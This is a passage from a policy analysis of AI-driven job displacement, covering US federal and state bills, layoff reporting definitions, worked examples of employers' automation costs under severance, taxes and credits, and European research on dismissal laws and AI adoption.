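The federal bills mostly deal with information, algorithmic management or help after a job loss:

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Senators Warner (D) and Hawley (R); Representatives Horsford and Jacobs (D) and Delegate Moylan (R) | Make companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department |
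| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | A bipartisan group including Senator Banks (R) | Improve the government's own data and research |
| No Robot Bosses Act | Senators Markey and Schatz (D); Representatives Bonamici and Deluzio (D) | Require human oversight of automated decisions about workers |
| Keep Call Centers in America Act | Senators Gallego (D) and Justice (R); Representatives McDonald Rivet (D) and Fitzpatrick (R) | Give callers access to a human agent; discourage moving call centres abroad |
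| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Senators Wyden, Schumer, Bennet and Warren (D) | Extend unemployment benefits |

Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the first of these bills in November 2025, and the House version followed in June 2026. Companies would report to the Labor Department, which would publish a report based on their data. The bill would cover more than a layoff notice does. Under the Senate version, companies would also have to report how many positions they decided not to fill because of AI, and Representative Sara Jacobs says the data would include hiring and retraining. An employer that decided not to replace customer-service staff who resigned, because AI could do their work, would therefore have to report those unfilled positions.

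The PREPARE Act relies less on what employers choose to disclose. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) describes the bipartisan push in the Senate for data on how AI affects work, and cites experts who expect AI to change people's tasks more than it causes mass unemployment. Hawley, by contrast, cites projections of 10–20% unemployment within five years. Congress would need very different policies in those two cases, which is a good reason to find out early which one is happening.

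The No Robot Bosses Act resembles California's SB 947 and has the same limits.

Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act would set federal minimum standards for unemployment benefits and cover more kinds of workers (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). It would put no new restriction on replacing workers. Benefits could last 52 weeks, instead of the usual maximum of 26, once unemployment reached 8.5%. Unemployment was 4.1% in October 2026, so AI could eliminate many jobs before the longer benefits began. People in a hard-hit occupation could be out of work for a year while the overall rate stayed low.

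None of the five bills would require an employer to justify an AI layoff or to keep anyone employed. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would require the companies that benefit most from AI to pay into a trust fund for workers (*Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026).

### Can Washington override the state laws?

Republicans in Congress have tried several times to override state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill. That November, Republican leaders looked for another way to pass such a measure (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but they failed again.

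President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and a federal agency can override one only if Congress has given it that power. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has made this argument against every federal attempt to override state AI laws since then (Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)).

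In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override some state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The bill is aimed at state laws on AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The laws in this section regulate employers that use AI, so most of them would probably stay in force.

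A broader ban like the 2025 one would be a greater threat to these state measures. It would clearly threaten SB 947, which regulates automated decisions directly, and probably the laws that keep AI out of teaching. SB 951 would be easier to defend as a rule about layoff notices. Ordinary layoff laws would be safest. New Jersey's severance rule, for instance, doesn't mention AI, so a ban on state AI laws shouldn't affect it.

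Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that this change won't end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. If the federal standard set a minimum, California could keep its stricter rules, but a uniform national rule might replace them with weaker protections for workers.

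The sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills. Most of the bills will then need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Trump's signature. The reporting bill seems to have the best chance, since it has sponsors from both parties, costs little and leaves employers free to automate. Those features also make it unlikely to save many jobs by itself.

### What better data could achieve

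Reliable notices would help displaced workers most if they arrived early and described the work in detail. A job centre that knows 60 bookkeepers are about to lose their jobs can prepare to help them. If it also knows that AI is taking over invoice processing across the region, it can avoid training them for the same work at another company. A union could use one employer's notices to bargain with the next.

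Legislators would also have a better basis for deciding how much to spend on retraining or benefits. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 951 noted that employers were increasingly citing AI as a reason for job cuts, but that Cal-WARN didn't require them to identify which layoffs AI had caused.

There is little sign that disclosure discourages layoffs by embarrassing employers, though in theory it could. Companies already tell investors that AI lets them manage with fewer people, and some do so proudly, so a label at the top of a state form is unlikely to embarrass them.

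Besides wanting to avoid bad press and trouble with unions, employers may not report AI's role because their lawyers dislike written statements that could be used in a lawsuit. If most of the people whom AI replaces are over 50, for example, a notice listing their job functions could help them argue that younger colleagues did similar work and kept their jobs. The person who fills in the form may also not know whether AI played a role, because the reasons for a layoff often come from several departments and a budget meeting.

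A state could catch some omissions by comparing the notices with companies' public statements. If a company told investors in March that an AI agent had replaced its support staff but left AI off its notice in April, the labour department could ask why. The department would need a clear power to demand documents and a penalty for false answers, and SB 951 adds neither.

Statistical agencies can also study AI's effects without relying on employers to say why they cut jobs. The Census Bureau already surveys businesses about their use of AI, and states have payroll records for unemployment insurance. If researchers could link the two, they could compare employment at similar companies that did and didn't adopt AI. The comparison wouldn't show why any particular worker lost their job, and companies that adopt AI may differ in other ways. But it would include positions that companies leave unfilled.

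### Defining a layoff caused by AI

Suppose a call centre with 300 employees dismisses 100 of them. Calls have fallen by 15%, which by itself would have cost 45 jobs. An AI agent accounts for the other 55. The number the company reports depends on the wording of the law:

| Test | AI layoffs to report |
|---|---|
| AI was the whole cause of the layoff | 0 |
| AI was a substantial cause | 55 |
| AI had any part in the layoff | 100 |

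The middle test gives the most sensible result and is close to California's, but "substantial" needs a number or an example. If AI had accounted for 20 of the 100 job cuts, one employer might report 20, while another might decide that the layoff as a whole wasn't substantially due to AI and report nothing. A simpler rule would require a figure whenever AI accounts for at least, say, ten job cuts in a layoff that already requires notice.

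The definition should also separate job cuts made because AI already does the work from cuts made because managers expect it to. A legislature needs the first figure to know what AI can do, while the expectations behind the second may prove wrong. If the call centre rehires 30 people after six months because the AI agent handles complaints badly, the employer should report that to the state too. Cuts made to pay for data centres or AI subscriptions need a third category.

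Employers also need a fixed period to review. An AI agent introduced two years before a layoff may well have made it possible, but by then managers will think of the layoff as a budget cut. A rule could cover any AI system that performs tasks of the dismissed workers and that the employer introduced in the past 24 months or plans to introduce in the next 12. An employer can check that against its purchase records rather than guess what it would have done without AI.

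The best evidence will often be the business case managers wrote to request funding. If it lists 55 salaries as savings, the company has already calculated the number it needs to put on the notice.

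## How do these rules change an employer's decision to automate?

Replacing a worker with AI pays if the savings over the employer's planning period exceed the cost of setting up the AI system and dismissing the worker. Severance, delays and taxes can stop a replacement that would save only a little. As AI gets cheaper, the same measures stop fewer replacements. Severance also doesn't protect a vacant post, since there is no worker to dismiss.

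### One job at two AI prices

Suppose an employee costs $60,000 a year in pay, taxes and benefits. An AI system that does the work equally well costs $40,000 a year plus $30,000 to set up, and the employer plans three years ahead. Over that period the employee would cost $180,000 and the AI system $150,000, so replacing the employee would save $30,000. If the employer had to pay $35,000 in severance, it would lose $5,000 by replacing the employee, so it would keep them.

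Now suppose the AI's price falls to $20,000 a year. The system then costs $90,000 over three years, so the employer gains $90,000 before severance and $55,000 after it. The employer would replace the employee unless severance exceeded $90,000, or 18 months of the employee's full cost.

If the post is vacant, the employer owes no severance. Even at the higher AI price, it gains $30,000 by installing the system instead of hiring someone.

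Severance of $35,000 is generous compared with the agreements described earlier. Under the Las Vegas hotel formula of $2,000 per year of service, an employee would need 17.5 years to get that much. Someone with five years would get $10,000, which wouldn't stop the employer from replacing them at either price.

The decision also depends on how far ahead the employer plans. With severance of $35,000 and AI that costs $40,000 a year, the employer needs 39 months to recover its costs, compared with 18 months without severance. A company that plans five years ahead would still replace the employee, if it trusts its forecast for that long.

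Severance can also delay a replacement without preventing it. When AI costs $20,000 a year, the employer loses about $3,300 in savings each month it waits, so $35,000 in severance equals about ten and a half months of lost savings. If the employee will retire in six months, the employer would rather wait than dismiss them.

### The same job under other rules

The table shows the employer's three-year gain under each kind of rule. It assumes that disclosure costs $1,000 in legal and office work, that consultation takes six months out of the three years, and that the tax is $12,000 a year for each AI system.

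| Rule | Employee in post, AI at $40,000 | Employee in post, AI at $20,000 | Vacant post, AI at $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30,000 | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| Disclosure in a layoff notice | $29,000 | $89,000 | $30,000 |
| Six months' consultation | $20,000 | $70,000 | $20,000 |
| Severance of $35,000 | –$5,000 | $55,000 | $30,000 |
| Tax of $12,000 a year | –$6,000 | $54,000 | –$6,000 |
| Union veto | $30,000 minus the price of consent, or nothing | $90,000 minus the price of consent, or nothing | $30,000 minus the price of consent, or nothing |
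| Work reserved for people | No replacement | No replacement | No replacement |

Disclosure hardly changes the result unless the employer expects bad press or a lawsuit to cost it much more than the paperwork.

Delay alone would have to last 18 months to remove the employer's gain from the replacement if AI costs $40,000 a year, and 27 months if it costs $20,000. Delay could even increase the gain, from $30,000 to $70,000, if the annual price of AI falls from $40,000 to $20,000 during six months of talks.

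Information the employer gains in those talks can matter more than the delay. Suppose the union shows that someone would have to spend a quarter of their time correcting the AI's mistakes, at a cost of $15,000 a year. The employer would then lose $15,000 by replacing the employee at the higher AI price, but would still gain $45,000 at the lower price.

A union with a veto can refuse outright or consent in exchange for payment. The employer would pay at most what it gains from automating, which is $30,000 at the higher AI price and $90,000 at the lower one. A veto therefore becomes more valuable as AI improves, while a fixed severance formula deters employers less. But a union may be more willing to consent to automating a vacant post, because none of its members would lose a job.

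The tax applies whether or not anyone holds the post. Reserving the work for people has the same advantage and prevents automation however low the price of AI falls, but once AI is cheap, the employer gives up a saving of $90,000 on each job.

### When the employer's gain is a loss for others

The employer's calculation leaves out what the worker loses. Suppose the dismissed employee is out of work for some months, then takes a job at lower pay, and loses $45,000 in total. If AI costs $40,000 a year, the employer gains $30,000, so the two together are $15,000 worse off. If AI costs $20,000 a year, the employer gains $50,000, so together they are $5,000 better off, though the employee still loses $45,000.

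Severance of $45,000 would stop the replacement that does more harm than good and compensate the worker when the replacement is worth making. But no legislature knows each worker's loss, so a formula will set severance too high for some workers and too low for others.

So-so automation displaces workers but raises productivity only slightly. If an AI system cost $58,000 a year and nothing to set up, replacing the worker would save the employer just $2,000 a year. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggesting that technology may be biased towards this kind of automation.

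Taxes can make so-so automation profitable. A US employer pays a payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages, or $3,825 on a $50,000 salary. Without that tax, the employee in the example would cost $56,175, less than the $58,000 system. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that payroll taxes generally fund retirement and healthcare programmes, so displacement reduces the programmes' revenue just as more people may need them.

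Employers may also harm one another, because their workers are customers too. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas' model, each displaced worker reduces an industry's yearly sales by

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

where w is the worker's pay, η is the share of it that the worker recovers through a new job or benefits, and λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products. With pay of $60,000 and the paper's illustrative values of 0.3 for η and 0.5 for λ, the industry loses $21,000 a year.

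If ten equal firms share the market, the firm that replaces the worker bears $2,100 of the $21,000 loss, and its competitors bear the other $18,900. When AI costs $40,000, the firm saves $20,000 a year, leaving aside set-up costs, so it goes ahead. The ten firms together are $1,000 a year worse off for each worker replaced, but each firm does better by replacing workers, whatever the others do.

The paper's remedy is a tax equal to the competitors' loss, here $18,900 a year. Severance also helps because it cuts the firm's saving and gives the displaced worker money to spend, but it fully corrects the problem only if it replaces all the lost spending. A tax on profits doesn't help, because a firm that keeps 80% of its profits still gains by replacing the worker, though it gains less.

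This argument for a tax depends heavily on the lost spending not coming back. The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their extra profit in the industry. If they spent some of it there, the harm would be smaller. Firms in the model also produce as much as before and sell it at lower prices, but the model doesn't count this benefit to buyers because it measures incomes in money, not in what the money buys. If displaced workers found better-paid jobs, the same equations would imply a subsidy for automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because workers displaced in the past usually had large and lasting losses of earnings.

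### Slower adoption when workers can't borrow or retrain

A displaced worker's income often falls sharply and then partly recovers. Many displaced workers would borrow to get through the bad years, but few lenders want to lend to someone who has just lost a job. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) argues that firms therefore automate too quickly. A firm weighs present against future profits at the market interest rate, but a worker who can't borrow needs money now far more than that rate implies. Slowing automation keeps workers' incomes higher in the years when they need the money most.

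Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to US data, including the wages of different occupations since 1980. In the model, half of the eventual automation takes 16 years without intervention and 22 years under the best policy. The government would slow automation with a tax on automation investment that starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and falls to roughly zero by year 25.

The policy raises the welfare of workers in automated occupations by the equivalent of a 0.80% increase in consumption. It lowers the welfare of other workers by 0.19% and of new generations by 0.08%, for an overall gain of 0.20%. The government could help the displaced workers just as much by paying each of them a total of about $20,000 in wage top-ups. If it could afford this and reach them in time, this reason for slowing automation would largely disappear. AI could also spread much faster than the automation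 in the model. That would make the borrowing problem more urgent, but the possibility also makes the exact tax rates a poor guide.

Retraining can be another bottleneck. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), published in November, models two economies in which AI eventually takes over the same 35% of work. Adoption goes from 10% to 90% of that level in 14.6 years in one economy and in 4.4 years in the other. Both can retrain and place at most about 2.6% of the workforce each year. Faster adoption produces a longer queue, and the share of displaced workers who give up and leave the labour force for good rises from 8% to 26%.

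Faster adoption also brings the benefits of AI sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that it is worthwhile if AI's remaining gain in labour productivity is at least 7.2% when the value of free time to people who stop working is included, or at least 12.0% when only market output is counted. The OECD estimates he uses for comparison imply gains of about 4% and 9%, so faster adoption would be worthwhile only under the higher estimate and only if free time is included.

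An employer that dismisses someone at the peak also makes other job seekers wait longer for work. This costs them the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings, but only 0.46 years if the dismissal comes five years later. That is a good reason to delay a dismissal even if the job can't be saved permanently.

More training places could have much of the same effect. If the number of places doubled, a productivity gain of 3.4% would be enough to justify the faster path. The required gain also depends on how much work AI takes over, which nobody knows. If AI took over 25% of work instead of 35%, the required gain would fall from 7.2% to 3.8%. At 45%, it would rise to 9.9%.

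A rule that delayed every employer's automation by six months wouldn't reduce the number of people looking for work at the same time, because the layoffs would be just as close together. Severance pay that leads employers to wait for retirements and resignations would help more, since people leave at different times.

Other researchers have studied when a government should tax robots or AI to reduce inequality. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a model by Guerreiro and colleagues in which the best robot tax falls to zero as displaced workers retire and new workers choose their occupations knowing what machines can do. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) find in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* that a government should start taxing AI when people in cognitive jobs begin to consider switching to manual ones. These models and Beraja and Zorzi's justify a tax on different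 grounds, but none supports taxing automation simply because it replaces a person.

### What protection can cost

If a rule stops an employer from automating a job that would save $90,000, the employer loses that saving. It might have kept all the money as profit, but it might also have cut prices or hired people for other work. A rule that helps the current worker can therefore hurt customers and future employees.

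Severance can also discourage hiring, because new employees might later be expensive to dismiss. Under a formula of $2,000 per year of service, this effect is probably small, since someone hired today would be owed only $6,000 after three years. It would be larger in a country where dismissals often lead to long court cases that the employer might lose.

Some employers may even automate early to avoid these costs. Suppose a post is vacant, and filling it this year would cost $60,000 with a person or $62,000 with AI, but the employer expects the price of AI to drop to $40,000 next year. If it hires someone now, it will want to dismiss them in a year and will have to pay, say, $5,000, bringing the total to $65,000. Using AI from the start is $3,000 cheaper, so the protection removes a year of work that someone would otherwise have had.

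A model of wages and automation in *There is power in general equilibrium* (2023) gives this some theoretical support. In the model, policies that weaken workers' power make machinery less worthwhile, which suggests that stronger protections could make it more attractive. But the model deals with workers' power in general, not with severance or AI. Announcing a new law well in advance can also cause a rush of dismissals, since employers have a reason to dismiss people before it takes effect.

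### A simulated labour market with AI workers

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, October 2026) simulates a labour market in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people. The simulation has 300 human workers and 25 firms, each of which starts with eight positions and can add or cut them. Each AI system costs 70% of a human wage. People find openings slowly and one at a time, while each AI system without a job applies to five firms per period.

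Firms in the simulation follow nearly the same rule as the employer in the worked example. They dismiss a person if a capable AI system is available and the wage savings over 12 periods exceed the cost of firing. If the wage is 1 per period, an AI system that costs 0.7 per period saves 3.6 over that time, which is more than the standard firing cost of 2. Raising the firing cost to 8 rules out all dismissals.

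Over 30 runs, AI's arrival reduced employment by an average of 12.2 people when firms could dismiss workers and 5.0 when they couldn't. A ban on dismissals therefore saved 7.2 jobs. The other 5.0 were still lost because AI filled openings that people would otherwise have got. When dismissals were allowed, firms dismissed about 22 workers per run, and 94% of them found another job at some point.

The number of jobs lost depended more on how much sales rose when prices fell than on firing costs. When lower prices brought in few extra sales, AI eliminated 21.6 human jobs, and it still eliminated 13.0 when dismissals were banned. When sales responded strongly, firms grew so much that AI eliminated only one or two jobs.

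Making AI more expensive did not save jobs in the simulation. When AI cost 90% of the human wage, dismissals stopped completely, but the number of jobs lost rose from 12.2 to 22.4, and at 100% it reached 27.7. Firms had less reason to expand, and AI systems still took many of the openings because they were always available. That would be a serious problem for a tax on AI. The mechanism is partly realistic, because an employer can subscribe to an AI system today but may need months to recruit a person. However, an employer that prefers a person at the same price can wait for one, and Fofanah didn't test AI that costs more than people, as it would under a high tax.

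Wages in the simulation never change, and a single number describes what each AI system can do. Fofanah also chose simple values for the settings instead of estimating them from a real economy, and says that the results "put no numbers on real markets". The figures of 12.2 and 5.0 therefore don't predict what a ban on dismissals would achieve in any country. The simulation is useful for showing that employers under such a ban can still cut jobs by hiring fewer people.

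### Robot and token taxes

Governments can also change the price of AI directly. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data and AI companies, as well as automation taxes that employers would pay. Few of these are aimed directly at the decision to replace a worker.

Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in Congress in August 2026 that would tax tokens, the small chunks of text that an AI model reads and writes, to fund jobs if AI causes mass unemployment. The money would go to housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). Senator Mark Kelly's proposed trust fund would draw on technology companies' profits (Roll Call, 2026, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’*). A tax on AI companies' profits would affect an employer's decision to automate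 only if those companies raised their prices.

A tax on AI use changes an employer's decision only if the rate is high enough; otherwise it just raises money. In the worked example, a 25% tax would cancel the employer's gain when AI costs $40,000 a year, but the tax would have to be 150% when AI costs $20,000. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) favours a levy of about 3% on AI models' revenue. Even if the seller passed on the whole levy, it would cost the employer in the $40,000 case only $3,600 over three years, leaving a gain of $26,400. Such a levy could help pay for retraining, but it would save very few jobs.

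Researchers disagree over whether tokens are a sensible thing to tax. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that they track how much AI a company uses and are easy to audit. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* objects that a token is an accounting unit, not a unit of value. One model might use ten times as many tokens as another for the same task, so the tax could favour certain designs without keeping more people in work. But a fixed charge per token, unlike a percentage tax, doesn't shrink when AI gets cheaper.

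Every tax on AI use has a more basic problem because it charges companies the same for the same amount of AI, whether they give it to all their staff and dismiss nobody or use it to replace people. A levy on AI layoffs would avoid this, but it would give employers one more reason to deny AI's role, and it would not apply when they leave vacant posts unfilled.

A tax on physical robots is easier to administer because an inspector can count them, but it doesn't cover software that does office work. Beraja and Zorzi mention two narrow versions: an excise tax on autonomous vehicles in Nevada and a proposal in Geneva to tax automated cashiers.

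Opponents of robot and token taxes worry about competitiveness. An opinion article in The Korea Times (2025) argues against them and recommends larger tax credits for investment, with the proceeds of growth going to education and retraining. Hardly any country has made automation more expensive, so most of this debate relies on models.

### South Korea's cut in automation tax credits

South Korea comes closest to a real test. Companies there could deduct part of the cost of automation equipment from their tax bill. In August 2017 the government announced that it would reduce this credit, and Yoon (2017) wrote in *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'* that this might slow automation. In 2018 the credit fell from 5% to 3% of the purchase price for medium-sized firms and from 3% to 1% for large ones, but stayed at 7% for small firms.

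The government reduced a subsidy rather than introducing a tax, but the effect on a buyer's costs is the same. A medium-sized firm that bought $100,000 of equipment now paid $2,000 more after tax.

Braun (2026), in *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*, reports that robot installations in South Korean industries fell by 28% compared with the same industries in Japan. This is a surprisingly large response to a 2% increase in cost, especially as only about a quarter of large firms claimed the credit. Japanese installations also varied a lot from year to year, which makes the comparison less reliable. But within South Korea, installations fell more in industries where the reform affected more firms, so the credit probably mattered. Some large companies may also have cut their investment because a new government had just announced other tax increases for them and they expected more.

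Whether the reform created jobs is less clear. An earlier version, *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues, 2025), reports that affected firms increased employment. The fuller results in Braun's dissertation show an increase only among firms with easier access to money, and an average effect statistically indistinguishable from zero. Kang and colleagues, cited by Braun, found 3.8% more employment in one group of mid-sized firms, though earnings per worker fell.

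The firms with easier access to money also improved their sales and profits, while firms short of money invested less and showed no such improvement. The gains at the first group suggest that the old credit had encouraged them to buy robots that weren't worth their full cost. This is a better argument for ending subsidies than for adding a tax. The government temporarily raised the credit again in 2020, according to Deloitte's *Survey of Global Investment and Innovation Incentives* (2020).

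### California's credit for employing journalists

California has made local journalists cheaper to employ instead of making AI more expensive. Under a law that Governor Newsom signed in September 2026, a local news organisation gets a yearly tax credit of $20,000 for each of its first five full-time journalists and $15,000 for each one after that. It gets another $15,000 when it adds a full-time journalist, according to Rebuild Local News' *California’s Community NEWS Act (AB 2222)* (2026), an explainer by the group that sponsored the law. The credit covers 2027 to 2031, and the state pays it in cash if the organisation owes too little tax to use it.

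Matt Pearce, the group's policy director, told Merchant that the credit "literally changes the math of automation". For a small newsroom, it reduces the cost of a $60,000 journalist to $40,000. At the higher AI price in the worked example, a publisher that replaced the journalist would now lose $30,000 over three years instead of gaining $30,000. At the lower AI price, it would still gain $30,000, down from $90,000 without the credit.

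Unlike severance, the credit also helps people the publisher hasn't hired yet. A new journalist in a small newsroom would cost $105,000 over three years after the credits, compared with $150,000 for AI at the higher price. At the lower price, AI would still be $15,000 cheaper.

The state pays for the credit by ending a tax deduction for executive pay above $1 million. California's tax agency estimates that over three years the credit will cost $104 million and ending the deduction will raise $152 million.

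Extending such a credit to the whole economy would be very hard. California has about 18 million payroll jobs, and a $20,000 credit for each would cost $360 billion a year, roughly the size of the state's budget. The state also pays for journalists whom publishers would have kept anyway. If one credit in five saved a job, each saved job would cost the state $100,000 a year, well above what the journalist in the example costs the publisher.

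## Do strict dismissal laws slow the adoption of AI and robots?

Two European studies from 2026 found less use of AI where dismissal laws are strict, but neither proves that the laws are the cause. Research on industrial robots has produced conflicting results. Even if strict laws slow the adoption of AI, they may not save jobs, because European firms that adopted AI have so far employed about as many people as before.

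### Two studies of AI adoption

If severance can make replacing a worker unprofitable, firms should use less AI in countries where dismissal is expensive. Canton (2026), an economist at the European Commission, tested this in *Nederlandse ontslagbescherming kan adoptie van AI vertragen* with a 2025 survey of almost 15,000 firms in Europe and elsewhere. Canton measured the strictness of dismissal law by the OECD's score for each country's rules on collective redundancies among permanent staff.

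Taken at face value, the estimate means a firm is 9.5 percentage points less likely to use AI if its country scores one point higher on the OECD's 0-to-6 scale. That is a big difference, given that only about 13% of Dutch firms use AI by Canton's count. The estimate allows for differences in productivity, industry, size, exports and access to skilled staff.

AI use rises with firm size more steeply in countries with looser dismissal laws, so countries differ much more in AI use among large firms than among small and medium-sized ones. A start-up can organise its work around AI from the beginning, but a large established company has to retrain, move or dismiss people it already employs. Canton's *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption* (2026) presents a model in which even some highly productive large firms choose not to adopt AI, because the cost of restructuring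 grows with their size.

This explanation fits Canton's finding that strict law has no clear link with cloud computing, because a firm can move its files to the cloud without reorganising anyone's job. But it doesn't fit the result for digital security well. That link is as strong as the link with AI, at 9.9 percentage points, although a firm hardly needs to dismiss people to protect itself better against hackers. Perhaps firms in strict-law countries are slower with several technologies for some other reason. Canton's method can't rule this out, because all firms in a country face the same law, so the study compares countries at one moment, however many firms answered.

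In *Artificial Intelligence: what drives adoption in EU countries?* (2026), Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey avoid part of this problem by comparing industries within each country. Their data come from Eurostat's survey of firms with at least ten employees and cover 15 EU countries and 24 industries between 2021 and 2025. They reason that dismissal law, if it matters, should matter most in industries where many people join and leave each year. They therefore multiply each country's OECD score, which here covers temporary contracts, permanent contracts and collective redundancies, by the industry's staff turnover in the United States. European turnover would be a poor measure because it may itself depend on dismissal law.

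When this combined measure is one standard deviation higher, the share of firms using at least three kinds of AI is 0.54 standard deviations lower, but the measure has no statistically significant link with the share of firms that use no AI. Strict law therefore seems to affect how widely firms use AI more than whether they try it. This is plausible because a firm can test a chatbot without changing anyone's job, but would probably have to reorganise to use AI in several departments.

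This comparison can't show how much more AI a country would have if it relaxed its dismissal law, because it removes everything that the country's industries have in common, including the law's average effect. It also relies on lasting differences between countries rather than on changes after a reform. When Cette and colleagues split the industries by turnover for another test, one group was mostly services and the other mostly manufacturing, and service firms in strict-law countries may use less AI for reasons unrelated to dismissal. The result does hold when the researchers use other measures of an industry's exposure and when they drop countries one at a time.

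Dismissal law may not matter more where turnover is high, because an employer whose staff often resign can shrink the team by leaving posts empty.

### Why the research on robots points both ways

Traverso, Vatiero and Zaninotto (2022), in *Robots and Labor Regulation*, compared 18 European countries and the United States between 2006 and 2016, before generative AI came into wide use. They found that the number of industrial robots per worker grew more slowly where dismissal law was stricter. They scored each country's law on nine points. On whether the law limits the permitted reasons for dismissal, for example, France scored 1, Britain 0.5 and the United States 0.

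This link with robots held only for limits on the employer's freedom to dismiss, not for purely procedural rules. If the same is true of AI, duties to notify and consult should slow adoption less than a requirement to justify each dismissal. Canton's result gives some reason to doubt this, though, because much of the law on collective redundancies is procedural.

Strict dismissal laws make investment riskier. Suppose a carmaker borrows €10 million for a robot line and sales collapse a year later. If it can't cut staff quickly, it has to pay both the lender and the idle workers. A carmaker that foresees this risk may not buy the robots.

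Presidente (2017), in *Labor Services At Will*, argued the opposite. An employer that can't easily adjust its staff would rather have machines, which it can switch off for a month without paying them. In Presidente's model, a firm chooses robots if

(w/ρ) × exp(ε(1 − f)σ²/2) > 1

where w is the wage, ρ is the price of a robot's work, σ² is how unpredictable the firm's costs are, ε is how easily the firm can shift work between tasks, and f is the share of its units that can adjust their staff freely. Suppose robots cost 10% more than people and ε is 2. If firms can hire and dismiss freely, f is 1 and the left side is 0.91, so they keep people. If they can't adjust at all, f is 0. The left side is then 1.07 for a firm with a σ² of 0.16, which buys robots, but 0.95 for a steadier firm with a σ² of 0.04, which doesn't.

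Presidente studied 14 countries from 1993 to 2013 and found that industries with volatile output used more robots where dismissal law was stricter. After Finland tightened its dismissal law in 2001, robot use in its most volatile industries grew faster than in Denmark, Norway and Sweden. The Finnish comparison covers only one reform, and other changes affecting those industries after 2001 could also explain the faster growth.

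Both findings can be true. Traverso and colleagues studied how fast robots spread overall, while Presidente studied the gap between volatile and steady industries. Strict dismissal laws could reduce robot use overall but reduce it least, or even increase it, in industries where employers most need flexibility. The model also leaves out the risk that discourages the carmaker, because it assumes the firm has already paid to install the robots.

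Traverso and colleagues found signs of both effects in their data. In industries with very expensive equipment, strict dismissal laws were associated with little or no reduction in robot use. When a few workers can stop a costly plant and are hard to dismiss, they have a lot of bargaining power, which gives the company a reason to replace them. This can lead to bad investments. In the 1980s, General Motors and Fiat automated heavily to weaken union representatives on the factory floor and ended up with more automation than was useful.

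| Study | Technology | Where dismissal law should matter most | Link with strict law there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canton | AI | Large firms | Less adoption |
| Cette and colleagues | AI | Industries with high staff turnover | Less adoption |
| Traverso and colleagues | Robots | Industries with expensive equipment | Little or no reduction |
| Presidente | Robots | Industries with volatile output | More adoption |

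The results for AI are partly surprising, because a company that rents an AI agent by the month has little investment to lose. That risk should therefore matter less than its wish to avoid employing people who are hard to dismiss. But most of the AI that firms used up to 2025 probably helped employees with their work rather than replacing them. The employer has to reorganise to use such a tool but depends on its staff as much as before.

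An agent that can do a whole job is more like Presidente's robot. As more companies get access to such agents, the link between strict dismissal laws and low adoption could weaken or reverse. Traverso and colleagues expected something similar for robots, because the effect that favours automation was larger after 2011, when the machines were better. The Eurostat figures end in early 2025, which is too early to tell whether this is happening with AI.

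Strict dismissal laws may also affect what kind of technology firms choose. *Employment Protection and the Direction of Technology Adoption* (Manera and Uccioli, 2024) examines European reforms from 2000 to 2016 that relaxed the rules on temporary workers. After large reforms, the share of innovative firms that introduced new products rose by 15% relative to its earlier level. The share that specialised in new processes, which firms use to cut labour costs, fell by 35%. This is better evidence than a comparison of countries because it follows firms through a change in the law. It suggests that a country with strict rules could have less AI in total but use more of it to replace people.

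### Other explanations for Europe's lower adoption

In 2025 the OECD named stricter employment protection as a potential key reason why continental Europe trails the United States in high technology. The Trade Union Advisory Committee to the OECD (TUAC) rejected this in May 2026. TUAC's *Employment Protection Works* attributes the gap to Europe's fragmented capital markets and shortage of venture capital, and to America's public research spending and stronger links between universities and industry. TUAC adds that countries with very different dismissal laws often have similarly low AI investment.

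These are good explanations for why Europe has few large AI developers, but they are less convincing for adoption, because an insurer in Milan doesn't need venture capital to subscribe to an AI agent. TUAC is mostly responding to a claim about investment, while Canton and Cette and colleagues studied the use of the technology.

*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) offers a better rival explanation. In early 2026, 43% of American workers in its survey used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% in six European countries. Differences in workers' age, sex, education and occupation, and in industry and firm size, account for about 55% of the gap. Together with differences in whether employers encourage staff to use AI, they account for almost all of it.

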